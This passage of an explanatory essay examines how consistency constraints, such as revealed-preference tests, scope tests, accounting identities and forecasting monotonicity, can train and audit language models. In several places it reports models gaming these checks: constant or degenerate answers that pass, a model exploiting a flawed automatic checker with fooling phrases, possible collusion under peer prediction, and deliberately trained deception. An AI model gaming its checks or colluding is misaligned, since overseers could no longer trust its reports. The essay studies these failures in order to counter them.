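Claude Haiku 4.5's votes show why the tax test has to come first. In the first round, with an income of $75,000, it voted yes all 600 times, even when the tax was $3,000 a year. A model that always votes yes appears to value every policy at more than $3,000, so its votes can never show it valuing a larger policy below a smaller one. Alexander and Kling leave such comparisons unscored. Counting them as passes would have given Haiku an excellent record on scope, even though voting yes every time made it the least useful adviser.

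The same problem appeared when the researchers asked Haiku for the highest tax the family should accept. Its typical answers ranged from $575 to $1,650, even though the family in that version had a higher income. Similarly, in the 1992 oil-spill experiment, 34% of people asked whether they would pay $1,000 agreed, but only 3% of those who named their own figure offered that much. For both models and people, agreeing to an amount may be easier than choosing one. Alexander and Kling have not yet tested whether the order of the options affected the models' votes.

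Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra passed every theoretical test the researchers could score, but their values at an income of $75,000 were on average about four and six times, respectively, those of the people in the original survey. Their values also rose much faster with income than people's usually do. The human answers are uncertain too, so they are not an answer key, but these differences show how widely values can vary within the constraints.

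A simple rule would also pass these tests. Suppose a model advises a family to pay up to 2% of its income for any improvement that includes its own area, and up to 1% for any other. The model's support for the policy falls when the tax rises. The amount it advises paying rises with income, falls with distance, and never falls when the improvement or the area grows. But the rule takes no account of how the policy would affect the water. Alexander and Kling warn that their tests cannot distinguish such a rule from careful judgement.

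Training a model to copy people would also not necessarily improve its sensitivity to scope. In the original survey, people on average valued the three improvements at $316, $492 and $217 in their own area, and at $300, $463 and $207 across the whole region, which is roughly 25 times larger. The small drops may be due to chance, and the comparison is approximate because the local areas varied in size. But a model trained to match these figures would assign no extra value to a much larger clean-up.

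This is weak evidence about policy analysis in general, because it comes from one survey about one good and concerns what a policy is worth, not what it would do. To test predictions, an overseer could ask for separate forecasts of the same policy at several strengths, dates and budgets. Some relations between the answers would be certain to hold. For example, a programme's total cost by 2035 cannot be less than its total cost by 2030, unless it receives refunds. Many other relations would depend on how people respond to the policy.

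### Consistent choices under a budget

Policy advice often concerns how to divide a budget. Suppose a city has $10 million to spend on clinics and playgrounds, and asks a model how to divide it under two sets of prices.

| | Price of a clinic | Price of a playground | Recommended plan | Cost of the plan | Cost of the other plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First case | $1 million | $2 million | 2 clinics, 4 playgrounds | $10 million | $8 million |
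| Second case | $2 million | $1 million | 4 clinics, 2 playgrounds | $10 million | $8 million |

In the first case, the city could have bought four clinics and two playgrounds with $2 million left over, so recommending two clinics and four playgrounds implies that this second plan is better. The recommendation in the second case implies the opposite. No fixed ranking of the plans can explain both recommendations if the city would rather have more than less.

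Economists call this inference revealed preference. Let pₜ be the prices in case t and xₜ the plan chosen. The plan xₜ is directly revealed preferred to xₛ if xₛ cost no more at those prices, that is, if pₜ·xₛ ≤ pₜ·xₜ. These preferences can form chains, with A preferred to B and B to C. The Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference (GARP) says that if a chain leads from x to y, nobody should choose y when x costs strictly less.

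The economist Sydney Afriat proved that a finite set of choices satisfies GARP if and only if someone could have made all of them by maximising a single utility function, a number that measures how good each plan is. His theorem does for choices what de Finetti's does for probabilities. It also turns the test into a set of inequalities. The choices are consistent if there are utilities uₜ and positive numbers λₜ such that, for every pair of cases,

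uₛ − uₜ ≤ λₜ pₜ·(xₛ − xₜ).

In the example, the other plan is always $2 million cheaper, so the inequalities are u₂ − u₁ ≤ −2λ₁ and u₁ − u₂ ≤ −2λ₂. Adding them gives 0 ≤ −2(λ₁ + λ₂), which is impossible because both λs are positive.

GARP either holds or fails, but a violation score should also measure how badly it fails. *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles* (2024), a survey of the field, describes Afriat's efficiency index as arguably the most common measure. The method counts a preference only if the rejected plan cost at most a fraction e of the budget, and the index is the largest e at which no contradiction remains. In the example, each rejected plan cost 80% of the budget, so the index is 0.8. A consistent set of choices scores 1, and Andrews suggests using 1 minus the index as a training penalty.

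Andrews points out that the index can equal 1 even when GARP fails, if a rejected plan cost exactly the whole budget. Drawing the prices at random makes such ties practically impossible. Other measures calculate how much money a trader could extract from inconsistent choices, as Dutch-book scores do for probabilities. These measures detect every violation, but they can jump when a choice changes only slightly, which makes them awkward for training.

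Language models did well on this test early on. In *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT* (2023), Chen, Liu and colleagues had GPT-3.5 make 25 decisions in each of four areas (risk, saving over time, sharing with others, and food). Its average index was above 0.997 in every area, better than people scored in comparable experiments. Andrews notes that the test used only two goods per decision and relatively few budgets. With more goods and more budgets, it would be more likely to detect inconsistent choices.

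A harder test of this kind would still pass a model that follows a very simple rule, such as always spending half the budget on each good or spending everything on clinics. Both rules satisfy GARP at any prices because each maximises some utility function. A city could therefore get consistent advice that doesn't depend on how many clinics or playgrounds it needs.

### Teaching a model how consistent buyers behave

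A developer can also use GARP to create training data. Aguiar and Kashaev (2026) did this in *GARP-EFM* to improve Chronos-2, an Amazon model that forecasts how quantities change over time. They decided against a penalty, partly because a developer has to choose its weight and because the efficiency index may not reliably measure how people decide.

Instead, the researchers simulated 50,000 buyers. For each buyer, a program set random prices for three goods and divided the budget at random. It kept the purchase if the buyer's whole history still satisfied GARP, and otherwise drew again, until the buyer had made 50 purchases. The researchers trained Chronos-2 on 40,000 of these histories and used the other 10,000 to monitor the training.

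They then tested the model on 154 real people, who had each divided a budget among three assets at 50 different sets of prices. The model was given a person's first 35 choices and the remaining prices, and had to predict the rest of the choices. Training reduced the average error from 20.5 to 14.1 (31%) for the next choice, and from 17.3 to 14.2 (18%) over all 15 remaining choices.

This worked even though only 20 of the 154 people satisfied GARP. A constraint can therefore be a useful rough description of behaviour even when most people don't strictly follow it. However, over ten choices, the trained model predicted 33 people less accurately than the original model did.

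The results do not show how much of the improvement came from GARP. All the invented buyers also spent exactly their budget, so the model could have learned only that people with the same amount to spend buy less of something when its price doubles. To separate the two effects, the researchers could train another copy of the model on buyers who spend their whole budget but choose at random, without the GARP check.

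The model in the experiment could also base its forecasts on 35 real choices by each person. Governments want similar predictions when they tax a product, since a tax changes its price. They may have records of past purchases, but the prices in those records often changed for reasons that also affected demand, whereas the researchers set the prices in the experiment.

### Budgets that balance

An accounting identity is an equation that is true by definition. A government's deficit, for example, is its spending minus its revenue. If a model makes three forecasts, one in each of three separate conversations, and they are spending of $260 billion, revenue of $250 billion and a deficit of $30 billion, at least one is wrong. Such checks can find missing or double-counted items.

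Structural constraints cannot show whether people will behave as a forecast assumes. Suppose a government taxes $1,000 billion of income at 20% and plans to raise the rate to 25%. One projection assumes taxable income will stay the same, while another assumes it will fall by a tenth because people work less or find ways to avoid the tax. The government starts with a debt of $500 billion, and the example ignores interest.

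| | Income stays the same | Income falls by a tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Taxable income | $1,000 billion | $900 billion |
| Revenue at 25% | $250 billion | $225 billion |
| Spending | $260 billion | $260 billion |
| Deficit | $10 billion | $35 billion |
| Debt after one year | $510 billion | $535 billion |

Both columns balance, so their violation scores are zero, but their deficits differ by $25 billion. Only evidence about how taxpayers respond, such as the results of earlier tax changes, can help choose between them.

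The same problem affects models of a whole economy, where

private saving − private investment = government deficit + exports − imports.

If the deficit falls by $25 billion, something else has to change by the same amount. Households might save less, companies might invest more, or the country might export more. The accounting identity permits all of these, but they would have very different effects on jobs and living standards. Modellers often calculate one item as whatever makes the table balance, so the table balances however poor the other figures are, as with the correctors in climate models.

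### Who decides that a constraint applies?

A constraint that looks obvious can be wrong. For example, a higher tax rate does not always bring in more revenue. Suppose people would earn $1,000 billion without a tax, and each percentage point of tax reduces that income by $10 billion. A rate of 40% raises $240 billion, 50% raises $250 billion and 70% raises only $210 billion. A developer who penalised a model whenever it predicted that a higher rate would raise less revenue would teach it to give wrong answers for rates above 50%. The developer could safely require the model to predict that a rate of zero raises nothing.

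Other constraints depend on values, as the bail test depended on its researchers' view of fairness. Alexander and Kling expected a family to pay less for clean water far from home. That is a reasonable prediction about most families, but someone who cares equally about everyone's rivers could pay the same amount at any distance without making a mistake.

Caution about unknown risks is a harder case. Suppose an old treatment works for half of all patients and nobody knows how often a new one works. A model chooses to bet on the old treatment when the bet is on success, and again when the bet is on failure. The first choice implies that the new treatment has less than a 50% chance of success, and the second implies that it has more than a 50% chance, so no single probability fits both.

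Economists call this preference for known risks ambiguity aversion. It violates subjective expected utility, the standard theory in which a person has one set of probabilities and one utility function and chooses the option with the highest average utility. Andrews notes that some people might want an AI system to have this caution under real uncertainty. Training against every violation of the standard theory would remove that caution.

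Andrews therefore leaves the choice of axioms to the developer. In one alternative theory, the decision-maker considers a range of probabilities and judges each option by the worst of them. If the new treatment might work for anywhere from 40% to 60% of patients, a bet on its success and a bet on its failure each have a worst-case 40% chance of winning. It is then consistent to prefer the old treatment's 50% in both bets. This weaker theory permits more choices, including some that are mistakes.

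GARP assumes that one decision-maker with stable preferences made all the choices, which may not be true of a group. Suppose three council members rank projects as follows: roads, schools, clinics; schools, clinics, roads; and clinics, roads, schools. Two of the three prefer roads to schools, two prefer schools to clinics, and two prefer clinics to roads. A model that accurately reported these majority preferences would be inconsistent, and training it to be consistent would make it misreport one of the votes.

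The people who choose a constraint may also have an interest in the result. Exxon paid for the bird study, and according to Whitehead, BP paid for the 2015 adding-up test after its own spill in the Gulf of Mexico. Whitehead worked as a consultant for the State of Florida on the damage from the same spill. None of this shows that anyone's conclusions are wrong, but a stricter test favors the company facing a claim over the government making it.

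One precaution is to set the constraints before seeing the answers. Alexander and Kling recorded their predictions about income and the whole region before they collected the second round of votes. This prevented them from dropping a test that a model failed or adding one that it happened to pass. Recording the predictions early could not show whether they were the right ones to make.

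## What makes the constraints harder to game?

A developer can make constraints harder to game by adding information that an uninformative answer would contradict, or by giving the model less opportunity to fit its answers to one another. Each method rules out some degenerate answers but not all of them.

| Remedy | What it adds | What it removes | What can still pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcomes of questions that resolve soon | Facts about recent events | Constant answers and imagined futures at short range | The same patterns at long range |
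| A penalty for drifting from a frozen model | The model's earlier forecasts | A sudden move to constant or vague answers | The frozen model's own mistakes |
| Correct labels for selected questions | Answers where the model's own votes mislead it most | One popular answer to everything | Mistakes on subjects without labels |
| Unfamiliar checks | More logical relations | Patterns that fit only the familiar checks | Any fully coherent set of answers |
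| Separate sessions | Nothing, but they hide the other answers | Numbers adjusted to fit other visible numbers | Careless estimates that follow a consistent rule |
| Peer prediction | Other models' answers | Agreement on a constant answer | Mistakes that the models share |

### Training on questions that resolve soon

Outcome labels are the most direct anchor, and a developer can collect thousands of them for questions about the next few weeks. If 80% of the events in a set of questions happen, a model that answers 50% every time has a Brier score of 0.25, while one that answers 80% every time scores 0.8 × 0.2² + 0.2 × 0.8² = 0.16. Scoring against outcomes therefore penalizes the constant 50%. It also rewards a model for telling the events apart. If the evidence supports 95% for half of the events and 65% for the other half, those forecasts have an expected score of about 0.14.

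*Future-as-Label* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3-32B on 5,120 yes-or-no questions about events. For each question, the model could use only news articles published up to a certain date, and the event resolved after that date. A second model read later news to determine what had happened. The reward was log p if the event happened and log(1 − p) if it did not, where p was the forecast probability.

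Training reduced the Brier score, where lower is better, from 0.247 to 0.179 on 293 questions from Metaculus, and from 0.243 to 0.198 on 500 questions generated from news. Before training, the model barely beat the 0.25 that comes from always answering 50%. On the logarithmic score, where higher is better, it did worse than that constant answer, scoring −0.721 and −0.717 against −0.693. Training raised the model's scores to −0.574 and −0.598. The much larger Qwen3-235B, without this training, did worse than the trained model, with Brier scores of 0.211 and 0.226.

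### How far a near-term anchor reaches

Turtel and colleagues used questions that resolved within days to several weeks. Those outcomes could improve a forecast for 2050 only if the constraints linked them to it, or if the habits the model learned from them still applied to questions decades ahead.

Some constraints carry very little. Suppose outcome training has given a developer good reason to trust a 10% forecast that an event happens by the end of 2027. Monotonicity then allows any forecast from 10% to 100% for the end of 2050, so the anchor has excluded only a tenth of the possible range. The exact relation is

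P(by 2050) = 0.10 + 0.90 × P(between 2028 and 2050, given that it has not happened by the end of 2027).

Outcomes in 2027 do not determine how much higher the forecast for 2050 should be than the forecast for 2027. If the event has a 10% chance of happening in 2027 and in each later year until it happens, the forecast for 2050 should be 1 − 0.9²⁴, or 92%. If the yearly chance starts at 10% and halves each year, the forecast should be about 19%. If the event can happen only at a single vote in 2027, the forecast should stay at 10%. All three forecasts satisfy monotonicity, and only knowledge of the event can help choose among them.

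The alternative is to assume transfer, meaning that training on near-term questions improves a model's forecasting in general. The model might learn to weigh evidence better or to be less overconfident, which could also help with questions about 2050. But because a model can read the date in a question, it could learn to forecast carefully for the next few months and give consistent but uninformative answers for anything later.

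Some habits that help with short-range forecasts hurt long-range ones. Assuming that nothing will change is often a good rule for the next month. But if an event has a 1% chance of happening each month, independently of other months, it has about a 94% chance of happening within 24 years. A model that still answered 1% would be badly wrong but would satisfy monotonicity.

There is little evidence on whether training on short-term questions improves long-term forecasts. The model that Turtel and colleagues trained improved on questions written by people as well as on generated ones, but this doesn't show that the gains extend to longer horizons. The outcome training in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* made forecasts for 2028 somewhat more consistent, but nobody can score their accuracy yet. A developer could test transfer by training a model on questions that resolve within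 a month and testing it on ones that take six months, a year and two years. If the benefit shrank quickly as the horizon grew, there would be little reason to expect any benefit for forecasts about 2050.

### Staying close to a frozen model

A developer can also penalise a model for moving away from the forecasts it started with. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* combines this penalty with outcomes and constraints. For each question, one model first wrote related ones, including the negation, sets of alternatives that covered every outcome, and chains of events in which each implied the next. GPT-5.1 then searched the web and forecast all the questions, including the related ones. Finally, a smaller model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, revised all the forecasts. Its training minimised

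0.33 × Brier score + 0.33 × violation score + 0.34 × mean squared change from GPT-5.1's forecasts.

The Brier score covered only the original questions. For the related ones, the last term discourages empty answers. Suppose GPT-5.1 gives 80% to one of these events and 40% to its negation. Changing both to 50% removes the violation, but the mean squared change is (0.3² + 0.1²)/2, or 0.05. If the violation and the change have equal weight, 72% and 32% give the lowest combined penalty, 0.008. The penalty for answering 50% to both is about six times as large, even though that pair satisfies the constraint and the other pair doesn't.

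On 1,587 new questions, the revised forecasts had a Brier score of 0.138, 9.3% better than the 0.152 of GPT-5.1's originals. Violations fell by 82% to 90%. The smaller model also read GPT-5.1's reasons for each forecast. Without them, the Brier score improved by only 2.7%, so most of the gain depended on evidence about the events, which the numbers do not contain.

This anchor preserves the original model's mistakes. If GPT-5.1 had predicted that nothing would ever change, the penalty would have discouraged the smaller model from correcting that error.

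The developer also has to choose which answers to hold in place. In their study of judge models, Liao and colleagues turned off the usual drift penalty, which would have held back the overall verdicts they wanted to change, and kept only the penalty on individual rules. With the forecasts of 30% by 2040 and 20% by 2060, holding the 2040 forecast near its original value would stop the model from lowering it to satisfy the constraint, even if that forecast was the wrong one.

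### Choosing which answers to label

Training on majority votes can drive a model towards one answer for every question, and a few correct labels can help prevent this. In *When Self-Belief Misleads*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) studied which labels are worth obtaining. They had the model attempt each of about 17,400 maths problems eight times. They could look up the correct answer to 20% of the problems and relied on the model's votes for the rest.

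When majority votes were the only reward, accuracy rose and then collapsed. Training stayed stable when the researchers ignored every problem on which the majority was wrong, so the wrong votes were the main cause of the collapse.

Some wrong votes do more damage than others. To measure this, the researchers calculated the advantages of the eight attempts twice, once using the majority answer and once using the correct one, and took the distance between the two lists. Here an advantage is the reward minus the average, divided by the standard deviation. Suppose five attempts answer 12:

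- If 12 is correct, the distance is 0 and a label would change nothing.
- If the correct answer is 15 and no attempt found it, the distance is 2.83. A label would only stop training from rewarding 12.
- If one attempt answered 15, the distance is 4.88.
- If all three of the others answered 15, the distance is 5.66, the largest possible for eight attempts. A label would reverse every advantage.

Labels are therefore most valuable for problems where the vote penalizes several correct attempts. Calculating the distance requires the correct answer, so a developer cannot use it to decide which problems to label. Wang and colleagues' practical method, CARE, predicts the distance with two small classifiers, whose inputs are the model's internal activity, the lengths of its replies and the spread of its answers. CARE keeps the votes that look most reliable, which cover a quarter of the problems (a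 tenth for the smallest model). It obtains labels for the 20% of problems whose votes look most harmful and discards the rest.

The table gives average accuracy on six sets of maths problems.

| Training signal | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Votes only | 23.2% | 32.0% | 36.5% |
| Votes, plus labels for a random 20% | 22.9% | 32.2% | 35.5% |
| Votes, plus labels for the 20% with the largest true distance | 22.8% | 35.0% | 39.5% |
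| CARE | 25.7% | 37.1% | 43.6% |
| Correct labels for everything | 26.7% | 41.1% | 44.6% |

Randomly chosen labels did not prevent the collapse, while CARE kept training stable. CARE did this partly by choosing better labels and partly by discarding more than half of the problems. Discarding doubtful votes helped the other methods too. Random selection, for example, worked better when the researchers trained on the labelled 20% alone than when they added votes for the other 80%. On the smallest model, even labels chosen by the true distance did no better than random ones when the researchers kept the remaining votes.

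The choice of labels mattered more on logic puzzles about characters who always lie or always tell the truth. The smallest model scored 6.4% on these puzzles with random labels, 14.7% with labels chosen by the true distance, and 21.0% with CARE.

Nobody can label a forecast about 2050 with its outcome today, however much they spend. A developer could instead check present facts that affect many long-range forecasts, such as whether a treaty is still in force. CARE's classifiers would also have to learn from resolved questions, so using them on long-range forecasts would require another assumption that what they learned transfers.

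Evidence weaker than a correct label can also help. In *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Liao, Röhrich and colleagues (2026) gave extra votes to attempts whose calculations a program could confirm. On one set of competition problems, this raised a small model's accuracy from 15.8% with ordinary voting to 20.8%. Gupta and Joshi describe a similar experiment in which only 25% to 39% of the answers the checking tool approved were correct. Giving the approved answers extra votes still improved on ordinary voting in all 15 combinations of model and test, but using the tool to discard answers made results worse.

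### Checks the model has not practised

A wider variety of checks can catch a model that has learned to pass particular ones. But because the added checks supply only logical constraints and no facts about the world, they can't catch a model whose answers are fully coherent but wrong.

Paleka and colleagues suggest drawing a few checks at random for each question, which would take less computation than using all ten. If a developer draws two, there is a 53% chance of including at least one of the three checks that a model fails by always answering 50%. After ten questions, the chance of having caught such a model is over 99.9%. But random draws would catch the coin-flip pattern only if the model failed to recognise how the questions were related.

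They also suggest training against an adversary, a second model that writes checks the forecaster is likely to fail. They tested neither proposal. The closest evidence comes from chess, where Fluri and colleagues' genetic algorithm found serious contradictions up to ten times as often as random sampling. This shows that a search can expose more errors, but not that training on those errors would make a forecaster more accurate.

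An adversary could also exploit badly written questions. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, a judge model approved all but one of 1,581 negations, but rejected 35 of 404 sets of alternatives. The researchers then read 50 approved sets of each kind and found no mistakes. The error rate for either kind could still be as high as 5.8%, since that rate would produce 50 clean sets about one time in 20. A few faulty sets in a random sample do little harm, but an adversary would search for them because even accurate forecasts fail them.

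There is better evidence for held-out checks, which the developer keeps out of training and uses only for testing. When Paleka and colleagues repaired a forecaster using one check, the improvement often carried over poorly to the others. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* reports large reductions in violations, but they were measured on new questions involving the same three kinds of relation that the model had trained on. These results don't show whether the model's conditional probabilities, for example, became more consistent.

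### Asking linked questions separately

A model can easily pass even an unfamiliar check if it is given all the linked questions at once. Wang and Stengel-Eskin (2025), in *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors*, argue that models shown several alternatives together can make their probabilities coherent "via simple arithmetic". The probabilities are then no longer a measure of the model's knowledge.

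For example, a model that knows little about someone called Kang Ji-hwan might, when asked about each year separately, give 60% to a birth year of 1980 and 60% to 1990. The total of 120% signals a problem, and dividing each figure by that total lowers it to 50%. If the model had seen both years together, it could have answered 50% for each straight away. The total would then have shown no problem, even though the model knew no more about the person.

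In a test of this on short factual questions, two models listed possible answers. In one version, each model stated its confidence in the whole list at once. In the other, it rated the same answers separately, and each rating was then divided by the total. Rating the answers separately reduced overconfidence, with calibration error falling from 0.338 to 0.213 for GPT-4.1 and from 0.535 to 0.208 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. However, the models' ability to give right answers higher confidence than wrong ones barely changed. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, this ability went from 0.632 to 0.607 for GPT-4.1 and from 0.566 to 0.595 for Gemini.

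The researchers had not trained these models to be consistent across sessions. A model with that training could still make the same careless estimate in each session and subtract it from 1 when asked about the negation, so its answers would be consistent even though it never saw the other one.

Showing a model the linked questions together is better for repairing its answers. The model in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* improved its forecasts by comparing the reasons behind them. A developer can therefore ask the questions separately to measure consistency and together to improve the answers.

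### Rewarding informative agreement

Under majority voting, models earn the full reward for agreeing on 0 every time. Peer prediction, a method that economists developed for surveys and online ratings, rewards an answer only if it helps predict someone else's. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, apply it to language models. A source and a target answer the same question. A third model, the expert, estimates the probability of the target's answer before and after seeing the source's. The source earns

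log P(target's answer, given the source's answer) − log P(target's answer).

If every model always answers 0, an expert with this information already assigns probability 1 to a 0, so the source earns log 1 − log 1 = 0.

Suppose a question is equally likely to have the answer yes or no, and two models are each right 80% of the time, independently. They agree with probability 0.8² + 0.2², or 68%. Agreement earns a reward of log(0.68/0.5), about 0.31, and disagreement earns log(0.32/0.5), about −0.45, so the average reward is +0.07. If one model starts reversing its answers while the other keeps answering as before, its average reward falls to −0.21.

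An equilibrium is a situation in which no participant can gain by changing only its own behaviour. When all the models share the same beliefs about how their answers are related, honest answering is an equilibrium, and no other equilibrium gives a higher reward. Everyone answering 0 is also an equilibrium, because each source gets no reward and cannot get one by changing only its own answers. The models can also reach an equilibrium by all reversing their answers, if the expert knows it, and they then get the same reward as honest models would.

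Models could even earn more than honest ones by agreeing on an irrelevant rule, such as answering yes whenever a question has an even number of letters. An expert that has learned that they always agree, but not why, would treat each answer as a perfect predictor of the next. The source would then earn log(1/0.5), about 0.69, on every question, roughly ten times the honest average. The theorem does not cover this case, because it assumes that each model can only report or alter its own private answer. Qiu and colleagues leave collusion as an open problem. Models that all hold the same false belief could earn a reward in much the same way without colluding.

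To test peer prediction in training, researchers first trained Llama-3.1-8B on 50,000 deceptive answers, which made it less accurate. They then used an expert model with only 135 million parameters to score answers from four copies of a Llama model, one of which was instructed to deceive. Training on 120,000 pairs of high-scoring and low-scoring answers recovered most of the lost accuracy, and worked better than using the ratings of a judge model with 7 billion parameters. The same training hardly changed ordinary Llama models, so the experiment shows that peer prediction can undo deception that researchers have added, but not that it can teach a model anything new.

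The method also worked when the expert was over 100 times smaller than the models it assessed, whereas judge models did worse than guessing against deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size. This could help oversee models more capable than their overseers. But only one of the four copies was deceptive in the training test. If most copies had shared the same false belief about 2050, the honest one might have received the low score.

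### Reward, repair and audit under pressure

A constraint needs more protection the more strongly a developer optimises against it. Repair by projection applies the least pressure, because it moves the answers only as far as needed to satisfy the constraint. For example, answers with a guaranteed profit of 0.02 on Andrews and Sarkar's measure need to move by no more than two percentage points, far too little to turn informed forecasts into a constant 50%. Training doesn't limit how far the answers move unless the developer adds a limit.

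*Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* compared several ways of revising GPT-5.1's forecasts:

| Method | Change in Brier score | Change in violations among negations and alternatives | Change in monotonicity violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model trained on outcomes, constraints and closeness to the originals | −9.3% | −86% | −83% |
| Average of ten GPT-5.1 forecasts | −6.6% | −42% | −53% |
| Projection | −2.8% | −100% | −100% |
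| Language model without special training | +4.0% | −100% | −100% |

Projection removed every violation and slightly improved accuracy. The untrained language model also removed every violation, but it made the forecasts worse. The most accurate forecasts still contained some violations, so a developer who chose the method with the fewest violations would have rejected the most accurate one.

A consistency reward needs an anchor, such as labels or a trusted checker, throughout training, but the amount needed varies. Labels for 20% of the problems kept CARE stable. Gupta and Joshi describe a harder case, where a model had learned to exploit a flaw in its automatic checker. Using a trusted checker at every second step prevented a collapse, but the model kept producing the phrases that fooled the flawed one. For milder failures, using the trusted checker at every tenth step was enough.

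An audit can stay informative under this pressure if the developer keeps it out of the reward, but an audit that tracks only an average can miss serious damage. Gupta and Joshi cite a study of three models trained on their own answers. Average accuracy stayed level or rose, yet the models lost the ability to solve 21.6% of the problems and gained it for only 0.7%. A developer who compared the models with their earlier versions problem by problem would have noticed the losses.
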